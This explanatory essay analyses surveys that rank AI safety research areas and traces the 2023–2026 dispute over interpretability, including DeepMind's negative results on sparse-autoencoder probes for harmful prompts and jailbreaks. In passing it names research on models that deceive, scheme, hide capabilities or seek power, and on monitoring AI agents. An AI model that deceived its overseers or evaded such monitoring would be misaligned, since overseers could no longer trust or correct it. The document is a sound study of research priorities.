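These figures show that most respondents were not complete newcomers, but they only partly answer the criticism. A single respondent is enough to put an organisation on the list. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. The donation may also have attracted some groups more than others. Of the 93 alignment researchers for whom AE Studio made a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a training programme. Berg suggested that they chose it because it had publicly said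 it needed money, and noted that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

There is some evidence that junior and senior people ranked the directions similarly, which would make a junior sample matter less. AE Studio tried stricter rules about whom to include and found no statistically significant effect on its main results. A representative of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors, said that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities to the survey's respondents. However, applicants have a reason to prefer topics that mentors offer, so their choices are not entirely independent of the mentors'.

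A respondent who explored the data found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with around 75% of those who had not, so the survey was large enough to reveal some differences between more and less established researchers. The similar rankings therefore count against the idea that experience generally leads people to prefer a different direction. They are less informative about whether experience brings opinions closer together, because two groups can have the same average even if the members of one disagree much more among themselves.

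### Alexander's survey of people who make grants

Alexander asked readers of his blog who had experience in alignment, particularly in grantmaking, to compare the value of different things a funder might pay for. He reported the answers in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024). He received 61 responses and discarded 11, mostly because respondents failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

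Alexander's respondents managed very different amounts of money, so a dollar might not mean the same thing to each of them. He therefore asked them to value everything in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Someone might say, for example, that one new AI journalist was worth two such researchers. These answers are ratios, so unlike AE Studio's points, they can express a tenfold difference.

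One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander rounded the latter figure to $100,000 when he converted other answers into dollars. He warned that the estimates behind the median varied widely and that the results were only a very rough starting point.

The unit was a typical graduate, not the additional person a programme could accept with slightly more money. A commenter reported that $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. Another replied that the last person admitted is usually worse than the typical one, and that candidates have often already spent dozens or hundreds of hours studying the field at someone else's expense. The first commenter answered that MATS mentors use different criteria and rarely compete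 for the same people, so the cohort has no single ranking. The additional person might be worth at least 80% as much as a typical one.

Commenters used the median answers to compare other items. An AI journalist was worth about 1.2 typical technical researchers or 1.7 typical policy staff. An improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy was worth 93 typical policy staff or 4⅓ extraordinary ones, which makes an extraordinary policy person worth about 21 typical ones. By these figures, the difference between two people in the same field can be much larger than the difference between typical people in different fields. These comparisons do not show whether the next researcher should work on interpretability or agent foundations, because they do not compare technical programmes with each other.

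A ratio between two medians can also misrepresent what people think. Suppose three respondents value a journalist at 1, 2 and 4 researchers and, in the same order, a policy person at 2, 4 and 1. Both medians are 2, so the two appear equally valuable, yet two of the three respondents think a journalist is worth half as much as a policy person.

Some of the spread in answers probably came from the wording of the questions. One commenter thought the best person fitting the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher could have more than 10,000 times the impact of the worst. Two respondents who agreed about each person's value could still give very different answers if they pictured different people. Another commenter was unsure whether an AI academic meant a year of someone's work or a whole career, an ambiguity that could explain much of the fivefold difference between an academic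 and a typical technical researcher.

Clearer definitions do not always remove a disagreement. One commenter objected that respondents had greatly undervalued US policy, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. On the median answers, improving that policy by five points was worth the same as 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos. Another commenter replied that the five points had no clear meaning, and that any clarification would change the answer wildly. Someone then explained that the survey defined five points as moving the average policy outcome from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the range each respondent considered possible. The second commenter said this was better, but that they would still probably choose the videos because they did not think outcomes within that range differed much.

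### Experience, trust and outlook

Alexander tried giving more weight to respondents who had more experience or whom he respected or trusted more, but the answers did not change enough to interest him. If a minority had important information that the others lacked, and Alexander could recognise its members, their extra weight should have moved the results. Suppose 10 of the 50 respondents valued something ten times as highly as everyone else because of what they knew. With equal weights, the geometric mean would be about 1.6 times the majority's figure. If each of the ten counted as much as four other people, it would be about 3.2 times.

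The lack of a noticeable change is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that experienced people don't share a large body of information that others lack. Alexander had asked for people with experience, so the differences between them may have been too small to matter. His trust in someone may also be a poor guide to what that person knows. And if one experienced person had learned that policy work was better than it looked and another had learned the opposite, giving both more weight would barely change the average.

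A commenter looked for patterns within individuals' answers in Alexander's data, leaving out two questions that Alexander had added after some people had responded. The remaining answers formed three groups: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Respondents who placed a high value on one item in a group tended to place a high value on the others. Several analyses produced broadly the same pattern, though the details varied.

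Careless or random answers would not produce this pattern, so some of the disagreement must be systematic. Different outlooks could explain it. Someone who expects governments to determine how AI turns out has reason to value think tanks, policy staff and better regulation alike. Unequal information could have the same effect, since someone who has worked in government might know things that make every policy project look better or worse.

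But Alexander also compared people with policy experience to people with technical experience, and again found little difference. If the groups of answers mainly reflected what people had learned at work, or loyalty to their own field, policy and technical people should have answered differently. Outlook is therefore the more likely explanation, although a respondent might have learned about policy without working in it.

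AE Studio's personality questionnaires are weaker evidence that outlook influences people's positions on alignment. Respondents' scores predicted their positions on alignment questions better than chance. People who preferred smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones were slightly more supportive of theory, with a correlation of 0.19. This preference accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, and AE Studio examined so many relationships that one this weak could easily be a coincidence.

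## The 2025 expert survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas, narrow enough to separate one kind of interpretability from another. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results in May 2025. By comparison, AE Studio's respondents rated a few broad directions, and Alexander's did not compare technical programmes.

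### What the experts rated

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on the papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked in universities, and most of the rest in companies or non-profits. Each respondent picked one or more categories, out of 20, that matched their expertise and then saw all the areas in them. They could skip any area they did not know well enough.

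Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, with a maximum of 25.

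This comes close to asking how much good an extra dollar would do. If importance measured how much risk a full solution would remove, and tractability measured the share of that solution that $10 million would buy, multiplying them would give the reduction in risk from spending the money. But the threshold for severe harm is far below a global catastrophe, so a respondent might give a 5 both to an area that would prevent a $10 billion cyberattack and to one that would prevent human extinction.

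The two-year period also counts against slow research. Soares thought that work like MIRI's would take about a century at its existing pace, so even a supporter might doubt that two years of funding would produce measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may disadvantage long-term programmes.

### The ranking

O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The other 76 averaged between six and seven raters, and nearly half of them had five or fewer. The table shows the top six areas, the lowest, and several that correspond to programmes in the earlier disputes.

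| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
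| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
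| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

AI agents here are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Iterated distillation and amplification is a form of scalable oversight that breaks hard tasks into parts people can check and uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason about itself and the world it is part of. Embedded agency and decision theory together are the closest match in the survey to agent foundations.

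As in AE Studio's survey, evaluations did well and theory did badly. But raters were not hostile to agent foundations. On average, those who rated embedded agency were between neutral and agreeing that it is important, and roughly neutral on whether $10 million would make much difference. Eliciting latent knowledge and iterated distillation and amplification scored 4 or more for importance but ranked lower overall because their tractability scores were low. O'Brien and colleagues list both among the areas that may need more time and money.

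Two details of the report could mislead a funder. The 15 areas it lists as "most promising" are supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but the list is actually the top 15 by promise. It includes two areas that miss the cut-off on tractability, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanisms of reasoning in language models (3.50), and leaves out two that meet both cut-offs. The report also recommends "scalable oversight tools" for immediate funding, citing high promise and strong consensus, but the highest-ranked of the five areas in the scalable oversight category, debate, came 32nd. The recommendation fits the monitoring of AI agents much better.

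### Agreement and disagreement within interpretability

O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance of the ratings for the five areas with the strongest agreement and the ten with the most disagreement.

| Area | Importance variance (raters) | Tractability variance (raters) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 0.38 (16) | 0.20 (16) | 0.29 |
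| Multi-agent security | 0.29 (7) | 0.40 (6) | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.55 (8) | 0.33 (7) | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.44 (14) | 0.46 (15) | 0.45 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.50 (9) | 0.44 (9) | 0.47 |
| Specialised chips for encrypted data | 2.29 (7) | 1.33 (7) | 1.81 |
| Robustness to vague goals | 1.77 (6) | 1.87 (6) | 1.82 |
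| Causal incentives | 1.43 (10) | 2.32 (10) | 1.88 |
| Interpretability foundations | 2.55 (8) | 1.29 (7) | 1.92 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 1.95 (7) | 1.90 (6) | 1.93 |
| Tamper-proofing | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 1.30 (5) | 2.70 (5) | 2.00 |
| Datacentre security | 2.14 (7) | 2.29 (7) | 2.21 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 (7) | 2.17 (6) | 2.56 |
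| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 (12) | 2.97 (12) | 2.80 |

Feature and circuit analysis looks for the concepts a model represents (features) and the connected parts that carry out a computation (circuits). It is close to what Arb Research calls reverse engineering. Its seven raters disagreed about its importance more than if they had chosen at random among the five answers, which would give a variance of about 2. Only two sets of seven ratings have the published mean and variance: 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5. So four or five people thought the area important, two or three thought it wasn't, and nobody was neutral, although the mean was 3.43.

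By the same reasoning, the eight importance ratings for validating and applying interpretability methods must have been four 5s, three 4s and a 3. Everyone who chose the interpretability category saw all seven of its areas, so mostly the same people probably rated both areas, and harsher raters in one group probably don't explain the contrast. It more likely reflects the content of the areas. Validation means checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, and a person who distrusts current work on features and circuits has good reason to want that.

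The seven interpretability areas rank from 13th to 60th. In many other rankings, including Critch's and AE Studio's, "interpretability" is a single item. Two people can give that item the same score while thinking of different work, or different scores even though they would agree about each area. The comparison with agent foundations also depends on which area of interpretability is meant. Validating and applying interpretability methods has about 1.6 times the promise score of embedded agency, while feature and circuit analysis scores slightly lower than embedded agency. Someone who claims that interpretability is vastly better than agent foundations needs to say which kind of interpretability they mean, especially because researchers have argued since 2023 about whether the more ambitious kind can work.

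### How much of the ranking could be chance

Monitoring AI agents has an average importance rating 1.24 points higher than feature and circuit analysis. Dividing each area's variance by its number of raters gives a standard error for the gap of √(0.50/9 + 2.95/7), or about 0.69. With samples this small, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.8, so a larger group of similar experts might rate the two areas as equally important, even though they ranked 4th and 60th. The tractability gap is 1.06, with a standard error of 0.64. Both gaps favour monitoring, which makes a real difference more likely, but they are not independent because largely the same people rated importance and tractability.

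A single rating can also noticeably change an area's average and variance. If one rater who gave feature and circuit analysis a 1 for importance had given it a 4, its average would have been 3.86 and its variance 1.81.

Areas with few raters are most likely to end up at the extremes, since a few unusual answers are enough to move their averages. Four of the top five areas and all of the bottom four had at most four raters on either question. The perfect 5 for forecasting new capabilities came from three people.

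Chance explains only part of the ranking. The 76 average importance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.66. If the ratings of a typical area had a variance of 1, which is a guess within the range of the published figures, chance would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.43 and account for roughly 40% of the variance between areas. The rest could reflect real differences in what experts think, as well as differences in how harshly each area's raters scored. The survey is better evidence that evaluations rank above the theory of deep learning than that one area of evaluations ranks above another. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional".

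### What a five-point scale can express

The highest promise score, 21.25, is about 4.6 times the lowest. The scale could hardly have shown a vast difference in value between areas, so this ratio doesn't rule one out. The largest possible ratio is 25 to 1, which would require every respondent to give one area the top mark on both questions and another the bottom mark on both. A respondent who thought one area was a hundred times as valuable as another could not have recorded that.

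The ratio of 4.6 isn't meaningful, because it depends on how the answers are numbered. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4, the same responses would have given the top area a score almost ten times the bottom area's. On AE Studio's scale of −2 to +2, multiplying ratings wouldn't work, because two negative ratings would produce a positive score.

Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that a reduction in risk would be "significant", not how large they expected it to be. Someone certain that one area would cut the risk by a tenth and another by half might strongly agree both times. This probably happened near the top of the list. The nine importance ratings for monitoring AI agents must have been seven 5s, a 4 and a 3, so seven people could not rate any other area higher. Ratings close to the maximum also vary less. The five areas on which the experts agreed most all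 averaged 4 or more on both questions, so the experts may be less united about them than the ratings suggest.

Respondents who think an area is useless and those who think it is harmful both have to choose "strongly disagree", the lowest rating. One respondent worried that better forecasting of new capabilities, the top-ranked area, might speed up the development of those capabilities enough to cancel the safety benefits.

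The scores could still be compatible with large ratios if each point stood for a multiple. Monitoring AI agents scored 2.25 points higher than embedded agency on the two questions combined. Monitoring would be nearly five times as promising if each point meant a doubling, and about twelve times as promising if it meant a tripling. It would reach the tenfold threshold at a factor of about 2.8 per point. As far as anyone knows, respondents were not thinking in such units, so the survey provides almost no evidence for or against a claim that one area is vastly better than another.

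Multiplying the two averages can also understate the promise of areas that divide experts. Suppose half the raters give an area 5 on both questions and the other half give it 1 on both. Its averages are 3 and 3, so its promise is 9, the same as that of an area everybody rates 3 on both. Multiplying each person's two ratings before averaging would give the divided area (25 + 1)/2 = 13. This second method is closer to an expected value when one of two camps is right and nobody knows which. The published method may therefore undervalue controversial research such as feature and circuit analysis, if the same people thought it both important and tractable.

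### Different raters and their own fields

Different people usually rated the areas in different categories, which makes scores hard to compare across categories. The raters of embedded agency had chosen the theory and provable safety category, and many of them probably never rated an area of evaluations research. If the theory group were half a point harsher than everyone else on both questions, correcting for this would raise embedded agency from 59th place to about 35th. Nobody can calculate the true correction from the published averages. Comparisons within a category are safer because the raters overlap.

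Researchers may also overrate their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the responses were anonymous and they had not asked which areas each person worked in. They hoped that asking people to rate only areas they knew would at least spread the bias evenly. The ranking would stay the same if every group exaggerated by the same amount, but there is no particular reason to expect that. They also invited researchers who had written each area's exemplary papers, which made it more likely that an area's raters had a stake in it.

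The results give some indirect evidence about whether raters favoured their own fields. The science of evaluation attracted the most raters, 14 to 16 for each of its five areas, and all five ranked in the top 25. Those high ranks could reflect the value of evaluations or a preference for them among people who work on them. The theory category also had more raters than most, 10 to 12 per area, but its six areas ranked between 45th and 72nd, so loyalty to one's own field evidently did not raise every field's scores by much. The low marks for theory are more persuasive because they came from people who claimed expertise in it.

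However, that expertise may not have been in agent foundations. The theory category also includes formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has some property, and control theory, which engineers use to keep physical systems stable. A control theorist who rated embedded agency would count as a specialist in the survey even if they knew little about MIRI's work. The ratings of agent foundations may therefore reflect the views of researchers in related fields as much as those of researchers who work on it.

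### Disagreement that remains among specialists

If researchers disagree because some know more about an area than others, self-declared specialists in that area should mostly agree. They do in some areas, but in others they disagree about as much as the scale allows. The clearest case is verifiable and robust AI architectures, which covers designs that let people prove a system safe. It had twelve raters, and the published mean and variance of their importance ratings imply that nine answered 1 or 5 and none was neutral.

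Some of this disagreement may come from confusion about the question. The description of verifiable architectures included several different proposals, so raters might reasonably disagree because they had different ones in mind. Areas with concrete aims, such as detecting hidden capabilities, had much lower variance, although this is partly because their ratings were close to the top of the scale. But feature and circuit analysis is fairly well defined, and its raters probably agreed with each other about validating interpretability methods, so basic ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain their split over features and circuits. More plausibly, they disagree about whether the approach will ever explain the behaviour of a large model, although a few may have seen results that the others had not.

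The survey only partly carries out the specialist test. It shows how much specialists disagree, but not whether they disagree less than outsiders would, because outsiders did not rate the same areas. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their main field (most commonly five to ten years), but did not report whether the more experienced respondents agreed more closely. They recommend follow-up interviews or workshops to find out the reasons behind the ratings. These would help distinguish disagreements that arise because some specialists lack information from those that arise from differences in outlook.

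### Rankings published in 2026

The closest successor to the survey, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers only security. Researchers at the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven other experts rated how difficult each priority would be. The importance ranking uses average scores, while the cost-effectiveness ranking also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

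Only two priorities rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies came first for importance, and a public hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Ranking by cost-effectiveness instead of importance can therefore change most of the top ten, even when the importance scores stay the same.

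The two surveys gave similar results for confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and data while the model is running. In 2025 it scored 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. In 2026 it came fourth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The 2026 participants refined the priorities together at a workshop before scoring them there, so their answers may be less independent than those of people who filled in a questionnaire alone. An average of 14 ratings is also imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average would be about 0.27.

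Possible conflicts of interest are easier to examine here than in the 2025 survey. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells testing and auditing services, that several of the recommendations could expand its market, and that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could have favoured those interests. But the disclosure covers only the authors, so readers can't tell from it whether the participants favoured their own fields when they gave scores.

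A much larger study from the same year, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method. It ranks risks by severity but does not assess how well any research would reduce them. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, where there are no historical rates to guide an estimate. People who disagree about the size of a risk will also disagree about the value of research that would remove it, even if they know the research well.

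## The dispute over interpretability, 2023 to 2026

The argument over agent foundations went on for years with few results that both sides accepted. Interpretability researchers run experiments constantly, and supporters and critics often accept the same findings, so the dispute over interpretability is a better test of whether new results reduce disagreement. Between 2023 and 2026, results changed many researchers' opinions of one popular method but did much less to settle whether anyone should try to understand neural networks completely.

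### Segerie's objections and the replies

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected nearly all the ways in which people expected interpretability to reduce risk. He singled out for criticism the ideas that it would help researchers predict what future systems will be like and that auditors could use it to catch a deceptive model. In his view, researchers mainly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact. He also argued that it is better to pursue each safety goal directly, and that successful interpretability might help companies build more capable systems. Segerie deliberately overstated his claims, hoping that readers would dispute particular points.

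Segerie's objection to auditing is the most relevant to the later dispute. Some researchers hoped to list every concept a model represents and check the list for dangerous ones, a plan known as enumerative safety. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie called this plan very poorly specified and said that similar attempts on vision models had not quite worked.

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the whole approach, replying that big scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so a list of foreseeable uses will miss much of the value of new research. This is a fair point about science, but a supporter of agent foundations could say the same, so it is no reason to prefer one speculative programme to another.

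Another commenter pointed out that Segerie had listed alternatives to interpretability without arguing that they were valuable. For example, he had asserted that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had a bigger impact than most interpretability researchers. Showing that one programme is vastly better than another requires estimating the value of both, and Segerie had mostly examined interpretability. A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepted three of his general reasons for doubt as valid, but argued that a critique this broad must show that interpretability would fail to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of possible futures.

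### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers later tested the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, more thoroughly than any other method. A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. Researchers would like to read concepts from these lists, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than each list has numbers. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and the directions can overlap without much confusion if only a few concepts are active at once.

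An SAE is a separate network that tries to unpack the activations:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Call one of these lists *x*.
2. The first half of the SAE converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*, most of whose entries are zero. The entries are called latents, and some of Google DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 of them.
3. The second half rebuilds the original list by adding up one direction for each active latent, multiplied by that latent's value. Call the result *x̂*.
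4. Training adjusts the SAE to make the sum ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active latents) as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them.
5. Researchers look at the passages of text that activate a latent most strongly, and guess which concept it stands for.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the SAE has learned three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). It could rebuild the activation (1.4, 1.4) either as 1.4 of A plus 1.4 of B, or as 2 of C. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty favours C because it needs only one latent. If the passage was in fact about both A and B, the SAE's simpler description is wrong. With a real language model, researchers have no list of the true concepts, so they can't check the answer directly.

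### DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test of whether SAEs could help with a task that mattered outside interpretability. Their team had a stake in the answer, because its two main goals in an earlier update had been to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes that used only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental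 patterns.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The new prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

A probe's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single SAE latent could not even fit the training examples. A probe using around 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

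Smith and colleagues found a possible explanation when they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. The SAE had apparently lost information that mattered mainly for the new prompts.

SAEs did help the team find errors in the data. By looking at the latents that best separated the two classes, the team noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed clues like this before comparing the probes. This probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. However, other researchers had found such errors with simpler methods.

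A commenter raised a deeper objection, that the model's concept of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from people's. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then perform worse than a probe trained on people's labels. The commenter suggested that predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and admitted that it was hard to draw a clear conclusion. But they wanted a tool for detecting harmful intent as people understand it, and the SAE did this poorly whatever the reason.

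They said this result alone would not have changed their plans. But several other groups had also found that SAEs did no better than simple methods, and Smith and colleagues thought a real breakthrough should not have been so hard to demonstrate. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets but brought no consistent improvement when added to them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, about the same study, says that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win" but that each promising result disappeared once they found a strong enough rival method. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting the misuse of biology.

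Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. They said they might return to the research if they saw significant progress on the method's core problems, or a direction that looked particularly important and tractable.

This is close to the ideal test, because people who had worked on a method for years made a prediction, saw it fail, changed their minds and named the evidence that persuaded them. Social pressure may have played some part, since several groups were reporting disappointing results at once, but DeepMind's researchers had more reason than most to resist it.

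The results also weakened confidence in how researchers had been measuring progress. Newer SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately without becoming more useful for other tasks. Smith and colleagues described an SAE that would score very well for interpretability on average, even though everything important depended on a small set of uninterpretable latents. Rising scores were therefore weaker evidence of the method's usefulness than researchers had thought.

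### Why some people changed their minds more than others

In the discussion of DeepMind's post, a researcher who had used SAEs to remove an unwanted bias from a classifier said the results hardly changed their view. They had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to group activations, and believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a rough understanding should already be useful. They conceded that many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and that those people "probably do have a big update to make".

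Suppose one researcher gives SAEs a 30% chance of leading to a complete inventory of a model's concepts, and another gives them 2%. Both value SAEs at 100 units if they lead to an inventory and at 5, as a handy tool, if they don't. The first therefore values SAEs at 33.5 units and the second at 6.9. Then results arrive that both consider five times as likely if SAEs will never produce an inventory as if they will. The first researcher's chance falls to about 8% and the second's to 0.4%, which lowers their valuations to 12.5 and 5.4. The first valuation was nearly five times the second and is now 2.3 times the second. The first researcher's valuation fell much further, although both treated the evidence in the same way.

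The result affects only the chance that SAEs will lead to full understanding. Someone who expects full understanding to come from another method can accept all of DeepMind's numbers and remain almost as optimistic about reaching it.

### Four positions on what to do next

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI and now ran Anthropic, argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that nobody can stop AI from advancing but that people can change the order in which developers build things. He also thought that models might learn to deceive people or seek power, and that researchers lacked solid real-world examples partly because they couldn't catch a model in the act. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most model problems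 by 2027.

One public test of Amodei's target would be to plant flaws in a range of models and count how many auditors find. If they missed most of the flaws, his timetable would be wrong, but his argument for urgency would still hold, because he could reasonably say that slow progress was a reason to put more people on the problem. A critic could say the same failure was a reason to put them on other work. Even if both accepted the result, they might disagree more about funding than before.

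In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its internal parts, had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field, and contrasted DeepMind's decision with Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

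In the newsletter version of their article, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe DeepMind as giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. The version on AI Frontiers' website refers to SAEs instead, which is more accurate because DeepMind's tests were evidence about only that method, and its team planned to keep studying models' internals in other ways. One method's failure is only weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole, though a series of failures would be stronger evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott's position would be hard to defend if researchers explained how a large model works internally and used the explanation to predict behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

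Sceptics often argue that explanations must become more complex as systems do, until they are too complex to be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that complexity has not deterred biologists, and that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic, and designed and built by people. This is a reason to try, but biologists have studied organisms for a long time and still can't predict much of what one will do.

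Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team and was one of Smith's co-authors, gave up the ambitious aim but stayed in the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his team's move from reverse engineering to working on obstacles to a good outcome from AGI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, present-day problems chosen to resemble the ones that will matter. It tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail. Nanda also argued that more of the people who share his team's goals should work this way.

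He based this partly on how the ambitious work had gone. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda therefore had much more evidence than Segerie had in 2023, and he came to share some of Segerie's doubts about complete understanding. But he thought interpretability had already produced useful things for safety and would produce more. By his own standards, he would have reason to reconsider if ambitious methods repeatedly beat simple ones on proxy tasks.

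Leo Gao defended the goal that Nanda had dropped. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defined it as fully understanding how neural networks work, and said that reports of its death are "greatly exaggerated". He cited progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to what the network does, including his own team's work on circuit sparsity, which aims for circuits with few connections. He acknowledged that less ambitious approaches offer more immediate value, but thought that a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

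Gao's evidence is compatible with Nanda's, because Gao points to circuits that researchers have explained well and Nanda points to everything in large models that they haven't. If Gao is right, good explanations should gradually extend to larger models and more complicated behaviour. If circuits stayed simple only in small or specially trained networks, that would count heavily against his position.

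### New results in 2026

In February, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported further evidence against SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They had no true list of concepts to check SAEs against, so they created artificial data whose features they already knew. SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result counts against one defence of SAEs, that they might be finding the right concepts and performing poorly only because people had chosen unsuitable tasks.

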